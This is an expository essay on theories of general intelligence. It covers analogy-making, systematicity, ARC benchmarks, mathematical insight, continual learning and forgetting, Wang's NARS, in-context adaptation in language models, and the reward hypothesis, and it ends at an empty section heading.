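An analogy carries knowledge from a familiar subject to an unfamiliar one. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that people do this by matching relations between things and mostly ignoring what the things look like. Her standard example is the comparison between the solar system and the atom, which physicists found useful in the early twentieth century. A program that she later built with Brian Falkenhainer and Kenneth Forbus does the matching roughly like this:

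1. It starts with a description of each subject. The sun is hot and yellow, attracts the planet, and is more massive than the planet. The planet revolves around the sun, and the attraction and the difference in mass together cause it to do so. The nucleus attracts the electron and is more massive than the electron.
2. It pairs up relations of the same kind. Matching "attracts" with "attracts" pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron.
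3. It discards combinations that conflict. Attraction is mutual, so the electron also attracts the nucleus, which would pair the sun with the electron. The comparison of masses contradicts that pairing.
4. It prefers the match that preserves the largest connected set of relations, especially relations that cause or explain others. The sun's colour drops out because it isn't connected to anything.
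5. It carries over whatever the second description lacks. It proposes that the electron revolves around the nucleus, and that the attraction and the difference in mass are the cause.

The result is only a hypothesis, and physicists discovered in the 1920s that electrons don't follow orbits like those of planets. But the theory explains why comparing two things that look nothing alike can be so productive, while a resemblance in colour or size is usually unhelpful.

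In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that the program's designers had already done the hard part. The designers had selected the few relevant facts from everything known about the sun and had described both subjects in the same terms, which made the matching fairly easy. If the critics are right, analogy depends on the same unsolved question as concept formation, which is how a mind finds a good description.

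Language models don't need anyone to write the descriptions for them. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu found that GPT-3 matched or outperformed college students on several kinds of analogy problem. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then repeated some of the letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. People still did well, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply, so part of the models' success had depended on familiar material. Those models are long out of date, but changing a problem's surface details while keeping its structure is still a good way to test what a solver has understood.

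### Combining concepts systematically

Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". In 1988 Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, and Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist, called this systematicity and used it to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind. They explained it by proposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. A mind that has the ideas of John, Mary and loving, and a rule for combining them, can form both thoughts.

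A designer could wire a neural network that can represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John" just as easily as one that can represent both. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network might happen to be systematic, but that nothing about networks would explain why people always are. A network that did manipulate structured symbols would merely be another way to implement the older theory.

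Symbolic systems have a similar problem, because a programmer can write a rule that accepts "John" in one position and not in the other. Both sides need a further explanation of why actual minds are systematic. For networks, the obvious candidate is training.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested that idea in 2023. They taught people a few words of an invented language, in which one word might mean a red circle and another "do the previous thing three times". People combined the words correctly about 80% of the time. Lake and Baroni then trained a standard network on many thousands of similar small languages, changing the meanings of the words each time so that the network had to work out each language from the examples in its input instead of memorising meanings. When they tested it on an unfamiliar language without changing its connections, it did about as well as people.

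So an ordinary network can learn to be systematic. The result is an incomplete explanation, because Lake and Baroni generated the training languages from rules, and the network failed to produce sequences longer than those it had trained on. But it shifted the question from whether networks can combine concepts to what kind of experience teaches them to.

ARC-AGI-2 is a more demanding test of combination because its tasks require several rules at once. Leading models scored below 10% when it came out in 2025. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8%, which leaves little doubt that models can now combine rules in ways they have not seen before. Researchers are now asking whether a correct answer comes from the intended rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared the answers and stated rules of people and three reasoning models of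 that year on simple ARC-style tasks, and found that the models relied on shortcuts more often than people did. A shortcut is a rule that fits the examples by coincidence, such as one that depends on a colour's code number when the task is about shape.

Someone who has the right rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. *PotARCin* (2026) frames this as a question of whether the solver has acquired a reusable skill. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, even the best model solved fewer than 24% of tasks when each task required getting ten different test grids right. The model may still have solved most individual grids, since one that got each grid right 87% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about a quarter of the tasks. But such errors would differ from the ones people tend to make. A person who has understood that the line rebounds off the obstacle may slip occasionally, but they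 don't usually lose the rule between one grid and the next.

### Insight and the mathematics of 2026

Every ARC puzzle has an answer that its designer already knows. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that models can't go beyond such cases, because general intelligence also requires insight. His example asks whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. Trying arrangements one at a time could take millions of attempts. The insight is that opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Each domino has to cover one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

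The solver gets no closer to a solution until it thinks of colour. The answer is then obvious, and the same argument works on a board of any size. Roitblat accepts that models can repeat published insights but denies that they could solve an insight problem with no known answer.

Mathematical results from 2026 have made that claim outdated. In November, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means that, for yes-or-no questions about data, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who proposed the conjecture,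 wrote on his blog that a computer had checked the proof and that human experts had read and understood it.

Later that month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades. In a statement quoted on Aaronson's blog, the three said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

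The models could not have produced either result by checking cases one by one, though they may well have made many attempts, as a defender of Roitblat might point out. The theorem covers inputs of every size and the algorithm works on every network, so each needed a general argument, like the one about colours. Roitblat uses this generality to distinguish insight from brute force.

Two parts of his argument still hold. The first is about who frames the problem. A well-structured problem, in the sense he takes from Herbert Simon, has a definite test for a solution. Mathematical conjectures have one, since a proof either works or doesn't. People had also stated both of these problems precisely and decided they were worth solving. Many other problems still have to be framed. A city that floods may need a barrier, higher streets or fewer residents, and much of the difficulty is deciding which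 to work on. We can learn little from the proofs about how well models frame problems.

ARC-AGI-3 provides some evidence about a simpler form of it. Players aren't told the goal of a game, but there is always one to find, which isn't guaranteed in a flooded city. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down as logical statements, and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of the game and planning moves. Roitblat thought a model could change representations like this only if someone had designed both approaches into it.

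His other surviving point is that success doesn't reveal the method. It is the same point as the one about the two pupils who multiply differently. Experts who read a proof learn why the theorem is true, but not how the model arrived at the proof. It might have found a new way to see the problem, or it might have combined known techniques with unusual speed and persistence. (Human mathematicians do both, and their own reports of how an idea came to them aren't always reliable.)

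Roitblat also lists what people contribute to a model, including its architecture, its training data and the choice of problem, and concludes that the machine does little more than adjust numbers. The same argument would count against people, who didn't design their own brains and most of whom learned mathematics from textbooks that others wrote. The help a system received matters to Chollet's measure of efficiency, but it doesn't show that the system can't think of anything new.

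### What produces these abilities

Prediction at scale explains concept formation and combination as by-products of training. The same things appear in text in many arrangements, so a network that represents the things separately will predict better than one that memorises each arrangement. Reinforcement learning then rewards combinations that solve problems. This account fits the general rise in ARC scores. It also predicts that networks will learn shortcuts, because training favours whatever lowers the error, even if a person wouldn't recognise it as the right idea. It doesn't specify which concepts a network will form or when the network will apply them reliably.

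Chollet favoured program synthesis, in which a system writes a short program for each new task. In his 2019 sketch, the system has a small language of basic operations, such as finding, counting and reflecting objects. It generates programs that turn each example input into its output, reusing pieces that worked on earlier tasks, then runs the most promising ones on the new grid. Every program is a combination of parts, and the approach is a practical relative of Solomonoff's. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. With 100 basic operations, there are a million sequences of three and a trillion sequences of six, so the system needs a good way to choose which programs to try.

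In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that uses search, without a neural network, to find the rules that best compress the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. This suggests that the two methods solve partly different tasks. Search alone is still far behind the best models.

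Most of the stronger systems use a language model to decide which programs to try. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes several earlier ones. Ryan Greenblatt's system sampled so many programs that it cost around $400 a task. Eric Pang's kept a library of reusable concepts and scored 77.1% at an estimated $2.56 a task, which is some evidence that saving concepts makes later problems cheaper to solve. Jeremy Berman's scored 79.6% at $8.42 a task by evolving instructions in English instead of programs in Python, so explicit code may matter less than the cycle of proposing a rule, checking it against the examples and revising it.

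*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind, which scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs separately, and another step inspects and revises their solutions. For the games of ARC-AGI-3, each copy keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary choices rather than any single component, so the scores are hard to treat as evidence for any one theory.

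Symbolic architectures such as Soar and ACT-R explain combination most directly. A rule with variables, such as "if X is inside Y, colour X red", applies to any X and Y, so systematicity requires almost no extra mechanism. These architectures can also learn new rules. When Soar has no rule for what to do next, it works through the problem and stores the result as a rule for next time. But somebody usually has to supply symbols such as "inside" and "red", so these architectures don't explain how concepts form, and they face the same objection as Gentner's program.

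The theories may be less opposed than they seem, because they describe different levels. Training could produce the ability, while the trained network carries out something like program synthesis or symbolic reasoning when given a new task. Fodor and Pylyshyn would then be right that systematic thought needs structured representations, but wrong to treat networks as mere hardware, since training the network would have produced the structure. Astra's shorthand for the games is some evidence for this account, but a model can write in symbols without using them internally. To settle the matter, researchers would have to find the rule in the network's activity, change one part of it, and check that the model's answers to new tasks change as the altered rule predicts.

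## Adapting as the world changes

Adaptation is learning that continues while the environment and the tasks change. A driver who moves from France to Britain, for example, has to start keeping left. Most of what they know, such as how to brake and how to judge a gap in traffic, is still correct, and they would be dangerous if they forgot it while learning the new rule. An adaptive system has to replace what has become false and keep the rest, usually without anyone telling it which is which. Learning from a fixed set of examples doesn't pose this problem, because all the examples describe the same world.

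In the 1980s the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg called this the stability-plasticity dilemma. A plastic system learns quickly but may overwrite old knowledge, while a stable one keeps it but changes slowly. The dilemma arises even when a system learns only one number. Suppose a commuter estimates their journey time, and after each trip moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the error. If the fraction is 1/2, the estimate makes seven-eighths of the adjustment to a lasting change within three trips, but one freak delay of 40 minutes adds 20 minutes to it. If the fraction is 1/20, the same delay adds only two minutes, but the estimate takes 14 trips to make half the adjustment to a lasting change.

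The best fraction depends on how often the world changes, and people seem to take this into account. In 2007 Timothy Behrens and colleagues had volunteers choose repeatedly between two options. The chances of reward were steady in one phase and kept switching in another, and people revised their estimates faster in the switching phase. Active inference explains this naturally, since an agent that models how often the world changes should give old observations less weight when it expects change.

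### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks have a worse version of the problem, because the same connections store many things. Suppose a tiny network predicts how many extra visitors a museum will get. It has one weight, or connection strength, for holidays and one for rain, and its prediction is the sum of the weights that apply that day.

1. Its first task is to predict rainy holidays, which bring 200 extra visitors. Both weights start at zero and both contribute equally to the error, so training raises each to 100.
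2. Its second task is to predict dry holidays, which bring no extra visitors. Only the holiday weight applies on those days, so training lowers it from 100 to 0 and leaves the rain weight alone.
3. The network now predicts 100 extra visitors on a rainy holiday instead of 200, although nothing about rainy holidays has changed.

The network could do both tasks with a holiday weight of 0 and a rain weight of 200. Training on the second task doesn't lead to those weights because that task doesn't require a higher rain weight. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They trained a network to add 1 to other numbers and then trained it only on adding 2, and it soon lost most of what it had learned about adding 1.

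One remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones. If the museum network alternates between rainy and dry holidays, its weights settle at 0 and 200. This requires storing the old examples and spending time training on them. Another remedy, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, makes it harder to change the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. This protects old knowledge, but the more weights it protects, the less freedom the network has to learn something new.

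### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn new tasks, even when it doesn't need to remember old ones. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell apart two kinds of object in photographs, then two others, and so on for thousands of pairs. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower its score. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a linear network achieves.

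Part of the problem was that more and more of the network's units died. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its weights drift so far that this happens for every picture, small changes to the weights no longer affect the output, so training can't adjust them and the unit stays dead. Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to random values. Their 2024 paper in *Nature*, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, concludes that standard methods gradually lose plasticity until they learn no better than a shallow network.

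More recently, Prakash, He and colleagues found in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network fails on a new task, its error becomes almost flat in most directions. Most small changes to the weights then hardly affect the error, so gradient descent has little to follow. The networks in the original experiments were small, so the results don't show how soon a large language model would have the same problem.

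### Wang's theory of intelligence

Most theories treat adaptation as one of several things that an intelligent system does. Wang treats it as the definition of intelligence. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Knowledge is insufficient if the system has no procedure that would solve its problem perfectly, and resources are insufficient if it couldn't afford to run one. Such a system meets three conditions:

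- It is finite, so it has to manage its own limited speed and memory.
- It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value if it comes late.
- It is open, so it has to deal with tasks beyond its current skills and with evidence that contradicts its beliefs.

Wang uses "adaptation" to mean using past experience to predict the future and to divide limited resources among unlimited demands. It takes place within the lifetime of one system, which excludes evolution. An attempt to adapt counts as adaptation even if it fails. A sailor who plans a voyage around the usual winds has adapted, even if a freak storm ruins the voyage.

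In this theory, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or an ordinary program that always treats the same input the same way. Fixed abilities are often better. In a world that never changes, instinct is simpler and more efficient. Intelligence is useful when things change slowly enough for experience to remain a guide. In a completely unpredictable world neither helps, so the theory also implies where adaptation should fail.

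### How NARS scores and revises beliefs

Wang's reasoning program, NARS, treats every belief as open to revision. Wang (2012) gives each belief two scores. If the system has w relevant observations and w⁺ of them are favourable, then:

frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

Here k is a positive constant, usually 1. Suppose a bus has been on time on three mornings out of four. The belief that it comes on time has a frequency of 3/4, or 0.75, and a confidence of 4/5, or 0.80. One more morning would change the frequency to either 3/5 or 4/5. The gap between those values is 0.2, which is 1 minus the confidence, so confidence measures how hard it is for new evidence to change the belief. If the bus had been on time on 300 mornings out of 400, the frequency would still be 0.75, but the confidence would be 0.998.

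Now suppose a neighbour has kept separate records, in which the bus was on time on one morning out of five. That is a frequency of 0.20 and a confidence of 0.83. NARS revises its belief by adding up the evidence: the bus was on time on four mornings out of nine. The new frequency is 0.44, between the two old ones, and the new confidence is 0.90, higher than either. NARS does this only when the two sets of evidence don't overlap. If they do, it keeps the belief with the higher confidence, to avoid counting the same morning twice.

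New evidence can also change beliefs that it doesn't mention. *Inference Rules*, a web page about NARS, shows a run in which the program receives three conflicting statements: *a* is a kind of *b* (confidence 0.60), *b* is a kind of *c* (0.30), and *a* is not a kind of *c* (0.80). After some reasoning, the frequency of the first statement had fallen from 1 to 0.86 and that of the second from 1 to 0.47, while the third had barely changed. The belief with the least support changed most, and the contradiction did no damage elsewhere.

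The constant k determines how cautious the system is. To compare options, NARS pulls each frequency towards 1/2, more strongly when confidence is low. If k is 1, a bus that was on time 19 times out of 20 ranks equal with one that was on time six times out of six. If k is 2, the second bus needs nine out of nine to match the first. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" because he thinks there is generally no best value.

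This arithmetic handles conflicting evidence better than it handles a changing world. Suppose a bus is on time for 20 mornings, and then a new timetable makes it late every day. After five late mornings, the frequency is still 20/25, or 0.80. It takes 20 late mornings to reach 0.5, and most people would change how they get to work before then. Wang's basic rules leave out time, and he handles changes in the environment in a later layer of the logic. That layer is essential to his theory, because a system that gives old and new evidence equal weight can't adapt quickly after a change.

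### Objections to Wang's definition

Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence should not mention limited resources. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they say, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we would not consider a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Wang replies in his online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, that a system with unlimited resources differs in kind from a limited one, and that limited systems need not become more like it as they get more resources.

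AIXI illustrates the difference. It remembers everything and considers every program, including programs in which the rules change halfway through, so it adapts without having to choose what to forget. It therefore doesn't face the stability-plasticity dilemma and is a poor guide to how real systems handle it. The powerful computer is a weaker objection than it looks, because by "insufficient" Wang means insufficient for the problems a system faces, and any physical machine could face problems too large for it. The rat is harder to dismiss, because Wang says that, other things being equal, a system that uses its resources more efficiently is more intelligent. He therefore seems committed to ranking the rat above us.

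Crosby and Shevlin argue in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the definition excludes two kinds of intelligent system. One is the "Resilient Expert", which has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Their example is a bee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun, polarised light and its own movements. The other is the "Fragile Genius", such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe themselves.

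Wang can accommodate the composer, since nobody has a procedure for writing a great symphony and the composer has to work out each one. His assumption concerns a system's overall situation, so a bee could have all it needs for navigation and still lack knowledge elsewhere. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this reply and imagine an expert with plenty of knowledge in every domain. The disagreement is clearer here, since Wang would call what this expert has skill, and he distinguishes skill from the capacity to acquire it. His usage is consistent, but it implies that a system could become less intelligent by mastering everything it had to do.

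The word "adaptation" is also vague. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, points out that sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket. He would add to the definition that an intelligent system can work under arbitrary constraints, such as washing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, complains that the definition is unclear without the two and a half pages that explain it. Those pages exclude sand and evolution by requiring a system to learn from its own experience. They also count unsuccessful attempts as adaptation, so the definition can identify an adaptive system but doesn't measure how well it adapts.

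### Forgetting as a form of adaptation

A finite system in a changing world has to let some knowledge go, and it would ideally lose what it is least likely to need. ACT-R gives each fact in memory a base-level activation, which affects how quickly and reliably a person recalls it:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Each t is the time since one past use of the fact, and d sets how fast the effect of a use fades. Modellers usually set d to 0.5, so each use contributes 1/√t.

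Suppose someone used a hotel room number once, yesterday, and an old friend's address nine times, about 81 days ago. The room number contributes 1/√1 = 1 and the address contributes 9 × 1/√81 = 1, so both have an activation of ln 1 = 0 and are equally easy to recall. After another 19 days, the room number's total has fallen to 1/√20 = 0.22 and the address's to 9 × 1/√100 = 0.90. Their activations are now −1.50 and −0.11, so the address is easier to recall. The formula provides some plasticity, because a single recent use makes a fact quickly available, and some stability, because repeated use makes it last.

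Anderson and Schooler discovered that patterns in newspaper headlines match human forgetting, which supports the formula. They found similar patterns in what parents said to young children and in who sent Anderson email. In all three, items that had come up more often were more likely to come up again. Activation therefore works as an estimate of the odds that a person will need a fact. In the example, after 19 more days, those odds are about four times as high for the address as for the room number.

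The match shows that human forgetting suits these environments, but that may not be why forgetting has this shape. Averaging people who each forget at a different constant rate can produce a similar curve. Activation also tracks how often someone has used a fact, not whether it is still true. People who change a password keep typing the old one because they have used it hundreds of times. The formula explains that mistake, but some other process has to mark the old password as wrong.

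### How language models adapt after release

According to *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), commercial AI assistants overwhelmingly keep their weights frozen while people use them. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates. Freezing the weights is mostly how AI companies avoid catastrophic forgetting in their released models, but it means any adaptation has to come from what the model receives as input.

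The simplest form of adaptation is in-context learning, where a model learns from earlier material in the same input. It works immediately and can't damage the weights, but the input has a maximum length. Assistants that reach the limit often replace the older material with a summary, and later summarise the summaries. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* found that only 36.8% of the knowledge survived three rounds of summarising in its tests, compared with 80.4% when the knowledge was trained into the weights. If every round lost the same proportion, less than 4% would be left after ten rounds.

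External memory lasts longer. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave frozen models a store of written rules drawn from feedback on earlier tasks. Models with and without the store began with equal success rates, which then rose with the store as it filled up and stayed flat without it. This worked for both Mistral Large and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Reading the whole store for every question can become a burden as it grows, so *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) proposes linking the entries and retrieving only the relevant ones. Stores also fill up with outdated documents. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a review, concludes that stores need active forgetting, and mentions MemoryBank, which uses a forgetting curve modelled on human memory, much as ACT-R does.

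Researchers are also trying to update a model's weights after release. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learns to write instructions for updating itself. Its training rewards it for absorbing new material and penalises it for forgetting earlier material. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods and finds that the best one depends on what changes. Reinforcement learning during use adapted best to facts that had changed since training, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward.

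In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared adapting a model through its context with adapting it through its weights. They gave a small open model 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. They scored each task before the model could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without adaptation and 49.4% of the time with its earlier attempts in the input. Adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised this to 51.6%.

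The model with earlier attempts in its input spent less time looking things up, presumably because it could use what those attempts had found. It also often skipped checks that the current task needed, though reinforcement learning partly restored them. Skipping checks would be especially risky if the environment had changed, but each of the four environments stayed the same throughout. The study therefore shows how well a model learns a stable environment, but provides less evidence of how well it would adapt if the environment changed.

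### Whether in-context learning is adaptation

One reason for doubt is that a model might only be recognising a task it learned in training. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models worked examples with random answers instead of correct ones, and accuracy barely fell. The models seemed to use the examples to identify the task, not to learn how to do it. But in 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels, so that positive reviews were marked negative and negative ones positive. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, while the largest ones followed it even though it went against their training.

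A stronger case comes from Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a Kalamang grammar book and word list in its input, and the model then translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. It is very unlikely that the model already knew the language. This is adaptation by Wang's definition, because experience changed what the system did, and the definition doesn't require the change to be in the weights.

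The more serious limitation is that the change lasts only as long as the conversation. The model then returns to its earlier state, so a thousand such conversations leave it no better at Kalamang than one. An external memory can carry knowledge into later conversations, so the whole system adapts for longer than the model alone. But written notes are a limited substitute for practice, which eventually lets a person speak a language without looking up its rules in a grammar book.

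Prediction at scale explains both the ability to adapt and its limits. Every document has its own names, subject and style, so a model that adjusts to the first half of a document will predict the second half better. Training therefore rewards quick adaptation to each new document. In standard pretraining, the model can carry what it learns from one document to the next only through its weights, which stop changing when training ends. The theory therefore predicts that a model will adapt quickly within a conversation but carry nothing over to the next, unless developers add a memory or keep training the model.

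A fast in-context learner would score better on Chollet's measure for needing little experience, but the measure has no separate term for whether the skill lasts. Reward maximisation does give an agent a reason to retain skills it will need again, but only if its reward depends on what it does over a long life. If developers score each task separately and then wipe the context, the model gets no reward for remembering one task to help with the next.

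## Pursuing goals

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. The filings move straight towards a magnet, but if a card is put in between, they press against it indefinitely. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if he meets a wall, he climbs it or finds a way round. Goal-directed behaviour reaches the same end by different routes when obstacles appear. A theory of general intelligence has to explain how a system does this and how the system came to have that goal.

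A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching the heating on and off. If someone opens a window, it can only leave the heating on. A chess program also has a single goal, but there are a vast number of routes to checkmate, and when the opponent blocks one, the program looks for another. Unlike a person, it can't decide to let a nervous child win. People also take up new goals, weigh them against old ones, and sometimes give them up. Chess programs show how a machine can find new routes to a fixed goal, but it is harder to explain where goals come from.

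### Ascribing goals to a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide whether a system has goals without looking inside it. We can treat it as having beliefs and goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can predict its next move by asking what a player who wanted to win would do, without tracing its code. Treating a falling stone as having goals doesn't help, because physics already predicts its path.

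MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid with cheese on its left or its right, each equally likely. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and moves one way or the other. The calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a goal to test and score the outcomes, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
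2. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond the goal and its competence. Here, the behaviour is to move towards the cheese with some fixed probability.
3. Pick the level that best predicts the mouse's actual movements. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best probability is 0.8.
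4. Take the average natural logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to each move, and subtract the same average for a coin toss.

For this mouse, the first average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A coin toss gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, and a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure detects both success and failure that are unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

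A perfect thermostat would also score 0.69 for each decision to switch the heating on or off, and the scores add up over a series of decisions. The measure therefore captures how well a goal predicts behaviour in a given setting, not the ability to find new routes. To test that ability, a researcher would also have to vary the walls and open windows.

The result also depends on which goal the researcher tests. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 for wanting cheese but 0.69 for wanting to be on the left. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to cover a whole class of possible goals, but someone still has to choose the class, and if it is broad enough, any consistent behaviour will look perfectly goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The paper finds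 that looking for goals inside a system doesn't avoid the difficulty, since researchers must first decide what would count as a goal. It seems right that the score isn't objective, but some descriptions of the mouse are still better than others. Saying that it wants cheese still predicts its behaviour correctly after someone moves the cheese, unlike a list of its past movements.

### The reward hypothesis

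Reinforcement learning represents a goal as a stream of numbers, called rewards. The reward hypothesis is the claim that any goal can be represented this way. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes Richard Sutton's version, which equates "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" with maximising the expected total reward.

The hypothesis holds for some preferences and fails for others. Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out which in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). They considered an agent's preferences between possible futures, including gambles between futures, and proved that a reward signal can represent them exactly when they meet five conditions:

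- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- Its preferences don't go round in a circle.
- If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Nothing is infinitely good or bad. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Putting the same first step before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

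The first four are the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to show that a consistent agent acts as if it assigns a value to every outcome and maximises the expected value. The fifth splits the value of a whole future into separate rewards. Let v(h) be the value of a future h, and let v(s, h) be the value of a step s followed by h. For any two futures h and g, the condition requires that:

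v(s, h) − v(s, g) = γ × (v(h) − v(g))

It follows that v(s, h) − γv(h) equals v(s, g) − γv(g). This quantity is the same for every future, so it depends only on the step, and we can call it the reward for that step, r(s). Then:

v(s, h) = r(s) + γv(h)

The value of a future is the reward for its first step plus γ times the value of the rest. If γ is always 1, the value is the total reward.

Some reasonable preferences break these conditions. A hospital breaks the fourth if it would not accept any increase in the risk of a patient's death, however small, for any amount of money. A driver on an empty island breaks the fifth if they don't mind which side of the road they use so long as they never switch. Suppose the island has two roads, and the reward depends only on the road and the side. Keeping left earns a on the first road and c on the second, while keeping right earns b and d. To express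 the driver's preference, the totals for always keeping left (a + c) and always keeping right (b + d) must be equal, and both must be higher than the totals for switching (a + d and b + c). No choice of numbers can achieve this, because the first two totals add up to the same amount as the last two.

A reward that depends only on the current situation and action is a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks that no such reward can express. It also provides efficient algorithms that check whether a Markov reward can express a given task and, if so, construct one. The driver's problem is easily fixed by including the side they used last in the current situation, so that the reward can penalise switching. No amount of memory would fix the hospital's problem, because it gives one thing absolute priority over another, and a single number allows trade-offs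 between everything it counts.

### "Reward is enough"

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in "Reward is enough" (2021) that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence. A squirrel that gets reward only for staying fed has to recognise nuts, bury them, remember where they are, and stop other squirrels from stealing them. It doesn't need a separate objective for perception, memory or social understanding, because each helps to keep it fed. This also explains why the abilities work together so well, since they all serve the same end.

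The best evidence for the claim comes from games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, rewarded only for the result of each game. It rediscovered standard openings and learned to sacrifice pieces for long-term advantages. Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward hardly matters in a complicated enough world. A robot rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might eventually have to learn about tides, tools and people who also collect pebbles.

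One objection to explaining abilities by reward maximisation is that the reward has to come from somewhere. Developers choose it for a machine, and in animals the signals for hunger and pain evolved. A supporter can accept this, because the claim is about how abilities arise once there is a reward. But then reward maximisation doesn't explain where goals come from, which a theory of general intelligence also has to explain.

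Evolution may also have supplied many of the abilities. Squirrels raised indoors, which have never seen soil, still go through the motions of burying a nut, so they can't have learned this from reward during their own lives. Evolution selects for the number of surviving descendants, which a supporter could call a kind of reward, but this selection produced creatures that want other things. A squirrel doesn't receive its number of descendants as a reward or try to increase it, and people often enjoy sex while using contraception.

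Large language models raise another difficulty because they learn most of what they know by predicting text. One could count accurate prediction as a reward, but if any training objective counts as reward, explaining intelligence by reward maximisation no longer conflicts with explaining it by prediction at scale. Another open question, identified in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, is whether a reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

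### Legg and Hutter's measure

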